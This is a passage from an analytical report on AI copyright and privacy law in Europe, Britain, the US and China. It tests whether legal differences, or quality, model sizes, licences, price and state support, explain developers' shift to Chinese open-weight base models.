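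A developer may break the GDPR while training a model that another company later deploys. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the developer's breach does not make the second company's use unlawful. The second company must still follow the GDPR for any personal data it collects, such as its customers' prompts.

If the model still contains personal data, the second company has to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The Board tells it to consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the data. The company does not have to prove that every document was lawful, but it can't rely only on the fact that someone else trained the model.

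A European company that builds on Kimi K2.5 can easily search for rulings against Moonshot, but it can't find out where the training data came from, because Moonshot lists no sources. Developers who disclose more make this check easier, but they also give regulators and campaigners more to challenge. A secretive developer may therefore have a cleaner public record even if it has behaved no better.

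Regulators can order a company to delete a training set or, in serious cases, the model. But an order against the original developer of an open-weight model would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. Regulators would have to pursue the companies using those copies one at a time.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The best-known privacy actions against a Chinese developer involved a chat app, not a base model. On 30 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed that EU law did not apply to it. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February. The Korean regulator found that the company had transferred users' data abroad without proper consent, and DeepSeek resumed downloads in April.

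Both regulators were mainly concerned with the information people typed into the app and where DeepSeek sent it. The weights of R1 stayed on Hugging Face throughout. A company in Milan or Seoul that worried about the app could instead run the weights on its own servers without sending anything to China, though it would then be responsible for its own users' data.

The suspension of DeepSeek's app did not keep South Korean developers away from Chinese base models in general. In the Rockbridge study, the share of their new models built on a Chinese base more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of these models used Qwen, however, so the study can't show whether the suspension made developers less willing to use DeepSeek's weights.

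### Did exclusion change which models developers used?

No one appears to have published counts of Llama downloads or derivatives by user location for the period around Llama 4's release. The main public counts classify models by where their developers are headquartered, so they don't show where users are.

Most of Meta's fall from 44% to 11% of new derivatives worldwide must have come from developers whom Meta had not excluded. If developers in the EU had made 20% of all derivatives, used Llama as often as everyone else, and then abandoned it completely, Meta's share would have fallen only to about 35%. The exclusion alone could have brought it down to 11% only if the EU had produced three-quarters of the world's derivatives.

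The exclusion could still have mattered within Europe. To find out, a researcher could compare the EU with Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which have similar privacy laws but which Meta did not exclude:

effect of exclusion = change in Llama's share in the EU − change in Llama's share in the other three countries

If Llama's share of new multimodal derivatives fell from 30% to 10% in the EU and from 30% to 22% in the other countries, the estimated effect would be a loss of 12 percentage points. The researcher would then have to find out which models replaced Llama. If European developers moved to Google's Gemma or a French Mistral model, the exclusion did not help Chinese models.

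Llama 3.2 offers another check, because Meta withheld only the multimodal versions from the EU. If the exclusion mattered, the multimodal versions should have been less popular in the EU than elsewhere, relative to the text-only versions.

Downloads from Meta's own pages would be a poor measure of Llama's use in the EU, since Meta blocked them there and some people may have used copies from elsewhere. Counting derivatives is better but imperfect, because a European who broke the licence would have reason not to mention Llama on the derivative's page. Such omissions would make the exclusion look more effective than it was.

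Muse Glimmer now allows the reverse comparison. It scores within two points of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a model of similar size, on the four image and document tests that Hugging Face lists. If the exclusion was holding EU developers back, Meta's share should recover more in the EU than in Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

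## Whether copyright law reaches a model trained abroad

Copyright is territorial, so a developer who copies books onto servers in Virginia or Hangzhou is subject to American or Chinese law for that copying, whatever British or German law requires. This remains true if the developer later releases the resulting model in Europe, as MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains.

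A model trained abroad can be distributed without the books it was trained on. Someone in Berlin who downloads it gets a file of weights, and the download itself can infringe German copyright only if that file contains a copy of a protected work. If it doesn't, a strict law burdens a country's own developers without keeping out the products it was meant to prevent. Those developers must leave works out of training or pay for them, while competitors train elsewhere and sell to the same customers.

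If a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, every download is a new act of copying in the country where it happens, and training abroad offers much less protection. In November 2025, a British and a German court reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other on whether weights contain such a copy.

Territoriality can't explain why a developer in a country with strict training-data law would pick a Chinese base model over an American one, because both were trained abroad and the same territorial rule applies to each.

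### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, and it dropped its claim about training during the trial. It relied instead on a UK rule against importing an "infringing copy" in the course of business. Under that rule, an article made abroad counts as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

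On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an article under this rule. But it found no infringing copy because the model did not store Getty's images, according to Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. Getty had argued that the weights were infringing because Stability had copied the images while making them, not that the model stored the images. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, so her ruling may not be final.

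Under this ruling, a British company can download and run a model whose foreign developer copied Getty's entire catalogue, but it would need permission to copy those pictures itself for commercial training in Britain.

### The lyrics inside OpenAI's models

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, won its case against OpenAI in Munich on 11 November 2025. It had given OpenAI's models simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that comparing the answers with the original lyrics was enough to convince the court that the models had memorised them.

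The court held that the songs were "reproducibly fixed in the models", in the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and that exactly how memorisation works did not matter. According to gunnercooke's *AI in the sights*, it held OpenAI responsible for the copies, not the users who typed the prompts. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

Some training can still be lawful under the ruling. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) points out that the court applied the EU's text and data mining exception to training that does not lead to memorisation.

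Frosio (2025), in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, objects that the court misunderstood machine learning and was wrong to call memorisation reproduction. He divides model development into at least five stages and finds ordinary copies in the first, when the developer collects and converts the texts. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training records statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues instead that training may involve reproduction.

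"Statistical patterns" is a weak defence when a model returns a chorus word for word, though the phrase fairly describes what the model keeps from most of its training text. An MP3 file is also a set of numbers that looks nothing like a song, and nobody doubts it can be a copy of one. It is harder to say how much of a work a model must return, and within how many attempts, before a court should treat the work as stored.

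### A German ruling on American training

The same Munich court faced that problem on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a second case, against the American company Suno. Suno's model turns short text prompts into songs. The company trained it in the United States on millions of recordings from YouTube, which it obtained by getting around a download restriction called the Rolling Cipher. The judgment, which Conventus Law describes in detail, covers six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

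GEMA gave Suno's model each song's lyrics, title and a style label, but nothing about the melody. It entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. When an output had the original melody, the court concluded that the melody must have come from the model, and it accepted one matching output per song as proof. Suno replied that the model's parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA was claiming only six songs, and that models tend to memorise works that appear often in the training set.

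The court refused to hear an expert, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The best of 176 attempts will match a song more closely than a single attempt would. GEMA could have made the same number of attempts with the lyrics of similar songs released after Suno finished training, to see how often the model produced their tunes by chance. It would probably never produce a long and distinctive melody that way, but it might produce a short and conventional one.

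Even rare matches can add up to many copies. If a prompt reproduces a song once in 176 attempts and 10,000 people each enter the prompt once, about 57 of them will get the song. Suno's service had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024.

The court also prohibited Suno's copying in the United States, applying American rather than German copyright law to it. It studied the US cases itself and rejected fair use. Suno's outputs reproduced the songs, whereas the models' outputs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two cases that Anthropic and Meta won on training, had not reproduced the authors' books. The court treated Suno's evasion of YouTube's restriction as bad faith.

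A developer that trains a model abroad can therefore be sued in Europe over that training, but the court would apply the law of the place where the training happened. A German court hearing a case against a Chinese developer would have to decide whether Chinese law permits copying for training, a question Chinese courts have not settled.

Few rightholders could follow GEMA's example, because the court based its jurisdiction over the American training on a rule that only collecting societies can use. At least one infringement must also take place in Germany. The court did not say whether an American court would enforce its judgment, and Suno can appeal.

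### Downloading and hosting weights

The British and German rulings have very different consequences for people who use weights that someone else trained abroad:

| Activity | Britain, after Getty | Germany, after the two GEMA rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading weights for internal use | No infringing copy if the model does not store the works | A copy of any protected work that the model has memorised |
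| Hosting weights on a local server | Same as downloading | A copy of any memorised work |
| Offering the model to the public | Main risk is outputs that copy a work | Can infringe before anyone requests a song, if simple prompts can retrieve it |
| Using a service hosted abroad | No local copy of the weights | No local copy of the weights; the provider is responsible for outputs from simple prompts |

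Neither GEMA case involved open weights, so a German court could be more lenient with someone who only downloads them. Part of the Suno ruling depended on the company's control over the training and the service, whereas a start-up that fine-tunes Kimi had no influence over Moonshot's choice of training data. This lack of control might help the start-up against the claim that offering the model infringes copyright, but it would hardly help against the claim that the start-up's own server holds a copy.

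Fine-tuning usually doesn't remove copies of works contained in a base model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, the method Harvey used, leaves the original weights unchanged, so any lyrics they contain remain.

A company could move its servers out of Germany to avoid making a copy there, but would still be offering the model to German users. In a case about Anne Frank's writings, an Advocate General argued that putting a work on a website can count as communicating it to the public in a country the site isn't aimed at. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* suggests that this approach could make it easier to enforce copyright against models trained outside the EU.

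American courts have said little about whether weights are copies. The *Kadrey* court did not analyse the issue, as Taylor Wessing notes, and the Munich court left it open when it applied US law to Suno. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that weights meet the American definition of a copy because they are stable files from which a machine can recover the work. If so, a filter that blocks the output does not remove the copy. They also assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which is hard to reconcile with the fair-use rulings for Anthropic and Meta. Their argument about filters is more persuasive for works that a developer had no right to copy.

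### Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of this for all member states in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company sued after Google's Gemini chatbot gave a user a summary of an article published on one of the company's websites, about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

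Like Company relies on an EU right that protects press publishers against online uses of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. A Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a ruling to the judges, advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In his view, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

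He discussed training anyway. In his view, the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he would bar them from taking works from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, and from bypassing technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt. A refusal written into a website's terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which would put more of the burden on developers than the Hamburg appeals court did in the LAION case, which concerned the software of 2021.

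If the Court agrees, it will weaken one of the broadest statements in the Suno judgment. The Munich court held that training on protected works falls entirely outside the exception if current technology can't prevent memorisation, which would leave little room for a general rule that training is allowed. The Court could still agree with the Munich court that the exception does not cover a song stored in a finished model.

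At the hearing in the case, Advocate General Szpunar asked about the law governing foreign training, according to *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), he considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union and the status of "the trained model in itself". Both discussions are in the part on hypothetical matters, where he warns that some of his views are provisional. The Court could follow his proposed ruling without deciding either issue, which would leave open whether importing weights can infringe copyright.

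Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers is firmer. Publishers can't own the news, so a chatbot may repeat facts. But it can infringe their right if it gets around a paywall or a block on scraping to reach an article, or if its answer copies the article's form of expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. He thinks applying the right to such answers is consistent with territoriality. Any company that connects a base model to a search tool and serves European readers would face the same rule, wherever the model was trained. Like Company would probably lose, because its one example does not seem to meet the test.

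In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar says publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. But he acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may show up less in search results. This matters less for training, since Google lets publishers opt out of that separately.

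The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards AI services licensed and run by non-European multinationals. A rule that treats weights as copies of the training works could have that effect, because a large company can buy licences and keep its model on servers outside Europe, while a small European company that downloads open weights makes a copy in Europe.

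The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began deliberating in November, with no date set for the judgment.

### The AI Act as a condition of sale

The EU's AI Act is intended to close the territorial gap by regulating who may put a model on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly for respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the content used for training. According to Recital 106, the copyright duty applies to every provider on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

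Suppose Moonshot ignores a German newspaper's opt-out while training a model in China. It has not broken EU copyright law, which does not apply there, so it could argue that its copyright policy complies with that law. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, however, it must respect the opt-out if it wants to offer the model in Europe. A recital explains a law but can't create a duty that the law's articles lack. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) sets out the recital's conflict with territoriality, and MLex cites Quintais's view that the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

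Even if the broader reading is right, a breach of the AI Act is a matter for the European Commission and does not automatically give the newspaper a copyright claim. Obeying the Act does not protect a developer from such a claim either. Suno argued that it did, but the Munich court answered that a duty to be transparent does not give a developer permission to copy.

Open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The Act exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that requires large commercial users to sign a separate agreement does not qualify as open source for this exemption. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has such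 a clause, so the company probably has to prepare the documentation too.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those who sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and not to evade paywalls. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer.

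A company can comply with the EU AI Act without signing its code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, yet it has published a training summary for Muse Spark. Moonshot apparently had not published one for Kimi K2.5, judging by the blank entries in the European Open Source AI Index.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market. Models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. These powers threaten Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, more than they threaten a small laboratory with no European business.

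### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Kimi K2.5 gives an idea of how much training it takes to cross the guidelines' threshold for becoming a provider, about a third of the original training compute. The model uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used for the earlier model it started from. The estimate from the section on model quality gives:

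C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.05 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens uses about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. It would need about 10 trillion tokens to cross the threshold through ordinary training. Reinforcement learning could cross it with a smaller set of tasks, because the model generates a lot of text during training.

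The threshold is much lower if the original developer is so secretive that a company can't know or estimate the original compute. The guidelines then use a third of 10²³ operations, 10²³ being the level at which they start to treat a model as general-purpose. (The figure is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk.) For a model of Kimi's size, a third of 10²³ corresponds to about 174 billion tokens, nearly 60 times fewer than in the example above.

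A company that crosses the threshold has to account only for its own modification, so it must summarise only the data it added. The duty to describe the original data stays with the first developer. If Moonshot never publishes a summary for Kimi K2.5, no fine-tuner has to supply one.

The guidelines are stricter where the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, as Tencent's licences do. A company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. It would then have to provide a summary of training data it has probably never seen.

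### Legal risks for companies that build on open weights

Most companies that fine-tune a model will stay far below the compute threshold, but they can still be sued for copyright infringement. The law firm Reed Smith compares them with companies that pay for a closed model. Many closed-model providers promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues over the model's output, usually on condition that the customer leaves the built-in filters on. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, and the modified MIT licence that Moonshot uses for Kimi, typically disclaim all liability. If a German songwriter sues a Berlin start-up over lyrics that Kimi memorised, the start-up can't expect Moonshot to pay.

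The start-up doesn't know what Moonshot trained the model on, so it also can't check in advance which songs the model has memorised. It could test the model with simple prompts, as GEMA did, but only for works it thinks to ask about. A model with disclosed training data would be easier to check, but not necessarily safer to use. Reed Smith points out that disclosure does not mean the developer had licences, and that it can help rightholders find unlicensed works.

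Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can add to the risk by accidentally weakening the safeguards that stop it from reproducing protected text. The provider of a closed model can keep updating its filters, but a company running open weights gets only the safeguards that came with them. The company can filter the output itself, which should reduce the number of infringing answers, but under the Munich rulings the model on its server would still contain a copy of any song it had memorised.

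## Testing legal differences against other explanations for the shift to Chinese models

There is little sign that training-data law affected which base models developers adopted between 2023 and 2026. US developers have argued since 2025 that copyright law could decide the AI contest with China, and if it has that much influence, it should have affected those choices. Chinese models gained mainly because Alibaba and other companies offered good ones, in many sizes and at low cost, just as Meta was offering less. Fear of lawsuits may have made American companies more reluctant to publish weights, but the evidence for that is thin.

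### The argument that restricting training lets China win

In a submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) warned of "copyright arbitrage", in which Chinese developers ignore the copyright laws that bind American and European ones. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lose fair use. OpenAI had an interest in this argument because the New York Times had been suing it for copyright infringement since 2023.

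OpenAI's main claim is about what would happen if US courts ruled against developers. It listed copyright among China's existing advantages, but it also credited fair use for America's many AI start-ups and said the country still led. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, likewise described existing US copyright law as essential to American competitiveness.

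*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) explains how the law could do harm before any court restricts training. Hwang and Levine count more than 40 suits against leading American labs and warn of their likely "chilling effects" on the industry. They add that DeepSeek openly used a pirate library even though this technically broke Chinese rules.

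*Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025) adds that if the Communist Party saw copyright as an obstacle to its AI ambitions, it would change the law almost immediately, probably retroactively. Chinese developers who expect this have little reason to worry about the wording of the current statute.

Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* predicts that only American labs would obey a strict copyright ruling, and that Chinese tools trained on more copyrighted material would then be more likely to win global market share.

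Critics have mostly objected on principle. Illusion of More's *Inapt Mixing of National Defense with Copyright Law Raises Broader Questions* argues that national security is irrelevant to a fair use defence. Stephens (2025) argues in *Should We Throw Copyright Under the Bus to Compete with China* that copying China's approach would undermine American values. Both arguments could be right even if strict copyright law did help Chinese models.

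The U.S. Department of Justice makes a milder version of this argument in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The department takes no position on whether paid licensing would be feasible, but argues that it would at least slow innovation and might leave only the largest companies able to train models.

No American court has yet imposed a general licensing requirement, so nobody can test OpenAI's prediction directly. But if existing legal differences explain the shift to Chinese models, four things should be true.

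### Four predictions

If legal differences explain the shift, countries with permissive law should also produce popular models. Hwang and Levine name Japan, Singapore and Israel as possible havens for AI developers, but none of them has a model among the ten most downloaded in any of the seven size classes that Lambert and Brand track. Lambert and Brand's list of developers concentrates on the US, China and Europe, so it could miss a moderately popular Japanese model, but it is unlikely to miss one as popular as Qwen.

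Singapore is small, so its lack of a leading open model is weak evidence against the legal explanation. Japan is stronger evidence because it has a larger economy than France and a much looser training-data rule than the EU's, but has produced nothing comparable to France's Mistral. Permissive law might still help a country that already has enough chips, engineers and investment.

**If the law drove the shift, adoption should change after the law does**, perhaps with a year's delay while developers train new models. Europe's share of new derivatives rose to 58% and then fell to 4% under the same text and data mining exception. The AI Act's copyright duties took effect in August 2025, too late to explain most of the fall. By May 2025, according to Lambert and Brand, Meta and Google each had about 10% of new derivatives, substantially more than anyone except Qwen, so Mistral's share must already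 have been lower.

The EU's text and data mining exception became more restrictive in practice as more websites opted out, and Mistral knew the AI Act was coming. But Meta's models replaced Mistral's in 2024, while Meta was facing copyright suits.

The timing of legal changes in China is the reverse of what the legal explanation predicts. The 2023 rules required developers to respect intellectual property in training data, and China's share of new derivatives then rose from 10% to 70%. The Hangzhou ruling favorable to training came in 2024, probably too late to affect Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released that September. Lambert and Brand treat that release as the turning point in Qwen's rise.

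If training-data law explained the shift, developers under the same law should have had similar success. But at the start of 2026, Qwen had more than five times as many downloads as DeepSeek, though both are Chinese. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million downloads in total by March, less than a third of the American total.

Developers' preference between two companies can also reverse quickly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts derivatives on a public leaderboard. It reports 287 based on Meta's Llama 3 8B and 33 based on Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, both released in the first half of 2024. For the 3-billion-parameter models that the companies released that September, Llama had 55 derivatives and Qwen had 207. Neither the United States nor China changed its copyright statute in those months.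 The counts are incomplete because people choose which models to submit to a leaderboard, but a reversal this large suggests that developers were responding to particular models.

If lawsuits caused the shift by holding American developers back, the effect should have appeared early. Authors sued Meta in July 2023, but Llama's share of new derivatives peaked more than a year later, in August 2024, and Meta's lead in total downloads was largest in early 2025. Llama's usage on OpenRouter then collapsed after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months before Meta won the case.

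Meta kept using pirated books after the authors sued, and it said that Llama 4's training mixture was more than twice the size of Llama 3's. This makes it less likely that the suits had a delayed effect by limiting the data for Llama 4.

These comparisons involve only a few countries and companies, so they can't rule out a small legal effect, but they are hard to reconcile with a large one.

### Quality, range of sizes and Meta's retreat

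Quality explains the shift better, and the timing fits. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads about seven months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model usually take the best one.

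This works better for large models than for small ones. Arena's regional comparison follows each region's best model, which is usually large, while most downloads are of small models.

Some American officials and companies say that Chinese labs achieved this quality by distilling American models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. China calls such claims groundless. Jernite, Chen and colleagues are also sceptical in *China's AI Policies*, because American companies' own figures show that DeepSeek made little use of their models. If the accusation is right, Chinese labs benefited because American companies' terms of service are hard to enforce abroad, which is a different legal advantage from freedom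 to copy books and websites.

Qwen's range of model sizes explains why it did so much better than other Chinese models. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. Qwen has 27 of the 70 places, with at least one in every class. DeepSeek has seven, none of them for models under 10 billion parameters. A developer who needs a model for a laptop or a single graphics card can't use DeepSeek's large flagships.

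Meta has 16 of the 70 places, but none is for a Llama 4 model. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models had 109 billion parameters, so Meta offered developers no new small model. Meta then turned towards closed models. Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* quotes an American entrepreneur who uses Qwen and found Western open models "just not as interesting". Meta's retreat explains why Llama users had to look elsewhere, but not why so many chose Qwen over Google's Gemma, which also came in small sizes.

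### Licence terms

Qwen's usual licence, Apache 2.0, gives developers more freedom than Llama's. Meta requires a separate licence from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it released the model. It also requires developers who publish a derivative to start its name with "Llama", and it excluded EU developers from its multimodal models. Few companies are big enough for the first condition to apply, but a lawyer still has to read all three, whereas most software companies already know Apache 2.0.

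However, popularity does not closely follow licence terms. Mistral released its most popular early models under Apache 2.0 and still lost almost all its share of new derivatives. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B under a research licence that forbids commercial use without separate permission, yet its chat version is the third most downloaded model in its size class, ahead of every Llama model there. It was also the base of the 207 leaderboard derivatives. Students and hobbyists may ignore such terms, which a company selling a product can't do.

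Some Chinese licences contain unusual restrictions. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, one Tencent licence forbids uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries, which could cover discussion of Taiwan's status. CEPA also warns that disputes over such terms would go to Chinese courts. The warning doesn't apply to models under the MIT or Apache licences, which specify no court. DeepSeek V3 originally had a custom licence that restricted its use, but it still became one of the three most downloaded models in the largest size class.

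A permissive licence therefore probably helps a good model spread among companies but can't make a weaker model popular.

### Price

Adopters cite cost most often. An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% in every week from early February 2026, with a peak of 46%.

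These prices compare Chinese open models with American closed ones. Anyone with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price, and customers pay little more than the cost of running it, which depends on the model's size and design. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is also open-weight, so a developer who chooses it over a closed American model should save nearly as much as one who chooses a Chinese model of the same size and design.

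Price therefore explains why customers move from closed models to open ones, but not why the open ones they choose are Chinese. That depends on how many competitive open models each country offers. Jernite and colleagues find that fifteen Chinese organisations have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American organisations and eight from elsewhere.

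### State support and demand within China

A national explanation is more plausible for those fifteen organisations than for Qwen's success alone. Chinese governments have supported open models for years, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that this support played a substantial role, though not the only one. Jernite and colleagues describe state funds that invest in model developers and public money for computing centres. They contrast this with American policy, which works mostly through a few very large companies.

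The Chinese government also supplies data. Hwang and Levine describe "data exchanges", training for data labelers, and an October 2024 decision to make more public data available to companies. These measures may help developers more than any tolerance of copyright infringement, because they provide usable data lawfully.

The state also has a commercial reason to be interested in open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models let Chinese factories and logistics networks use AI cheaply, and that this use generates data about the physical world.

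State support can't explain why Qwen outgrew its Chinese rivals, since they could benefit from it too. It also didn't lead every company to publish its model weights. Under the same national policy, Baidu kept its main models closed until DeepSeek succeeded.

Chinese customers had their own reasons to want open models. sinocities reports in *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* that many distrust the security of cloud platforms. A company that won't send its data to Alibaba's servers can still run Alibaba's model on its own hardware.

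Demand in China also raises the global totals directly. Among research papers that use a single model family, Dunivin found that the share using open-weight models rose 23.1 percentage points from 2023 to 2026. Papers with a Chinese institution or an author with a Chinese name accounted for 60% of that rise but only 39% of the sample. Researchers at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely to use non-Chinese open models than researchers without Chinese links, so a general preference for openness doesn't explain the pattern. They may prefer models that work well in Chinese, that they can easily access, or that their colleagues already use.

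### Export controls and the GitHub study

US controls on advanced chips may have pushed Chinese developers towards publishing their models' weights. A lab with too few chips has reason to build models that need little computing power to run, and it can't easily serve customers worldwide from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the models on their own hardware.

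Jin and colleagues tested part of this idea with records from GitHub, the main site for sharing software. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make under their own accounts. They looked at the weeks around four US policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking
- the first broad controls on advanced chips, on 7 October 2022
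- the expansion of those controls on 17 October 2023
- a further revision on 2 December 2024

For each group of projects g and each week t, they calculated:

Δ(g, t) = average forks in week t − average forks in the week before the event

Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group associated with China, and by 0.012 in the group associated with the United States. The difference is 0.131, or about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. Comparing these changes with changes in projects unrelated to language models helps rule out a general increase in Chinese activity on GitHub.

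The researchers had to guess each developer's country from the time of day, so they assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers did not convert those times, the "Chinese" group includes everything developers in Berlin or Bangalore do during normal working hours and most of what developers in New York do in the morning. The study would then mainly compare activity at different times of day.

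Other events also fell within the five weeks after a policy change. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last policy change, and that release alone could have caused a surge of forks. Jin and colleagues therefore report an association between the controls and the increase, without claiming that one caused the other. The study also can't show why foreign developers adopted Chinese models, because it measures how often people copied software projects, not which models they built on.

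Their patent finding is also ambiguous. US patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies mention Chinese models in papers. Jin and colleagues suggest that companies leave Chinese models out of patents because of legal review and political caution. If so, companies may be using these models without disclosing it.

However, publication delay could explain much of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing, so most of those public in mid-2026 were first filed before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. If the gap remains in applications filed during 2026, caution will be the more likely explanation.

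### What adopters say they weigh

Chan and O'Brien report that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks because it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes him comparing the use of the most advanced models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cited cost. A vice-president at SmartBear, an American software company, said he also wanted faster responses and less dependence on labs that might become competitors (Kulp, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, 2026). eWeek's *Why More Businesses Are Choosing Cheaper Chinese AI Models* lists control over data and customisation as further reasons.

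Others have decided against Chinese models or use them cautiously. The head of the start-up Comment.io found that they weren't good enough for his product, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). An executive at a large American company worried about data privacy and about a ban that would force the company to rebuild its systems, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*. The technology chief of another firm told Arab News that some of his clients might be uncomfortable with Qwen.

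Censorship in Chinese models does not appear to be a primary concern for many Western users, according to Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, who was quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. A shop's chatbot, for example, gets far more questions about late orders than about censored topics such as Taiwan.

Copyright in training data rarely comes up as a reason for or against a model. The investor Nathan Benaich came closest when he told The Wire China (2025) that governments and companies with high-stakes uses naturally worry about what data a Chinese model was trained on, but he was talking about security and unwanted behaviour. Company lawyers may worry about copyright without telling reporters. If so, that should make Chinese models less attractive, since the developers disclose so little about their data and offer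 no protection against lawsuits.

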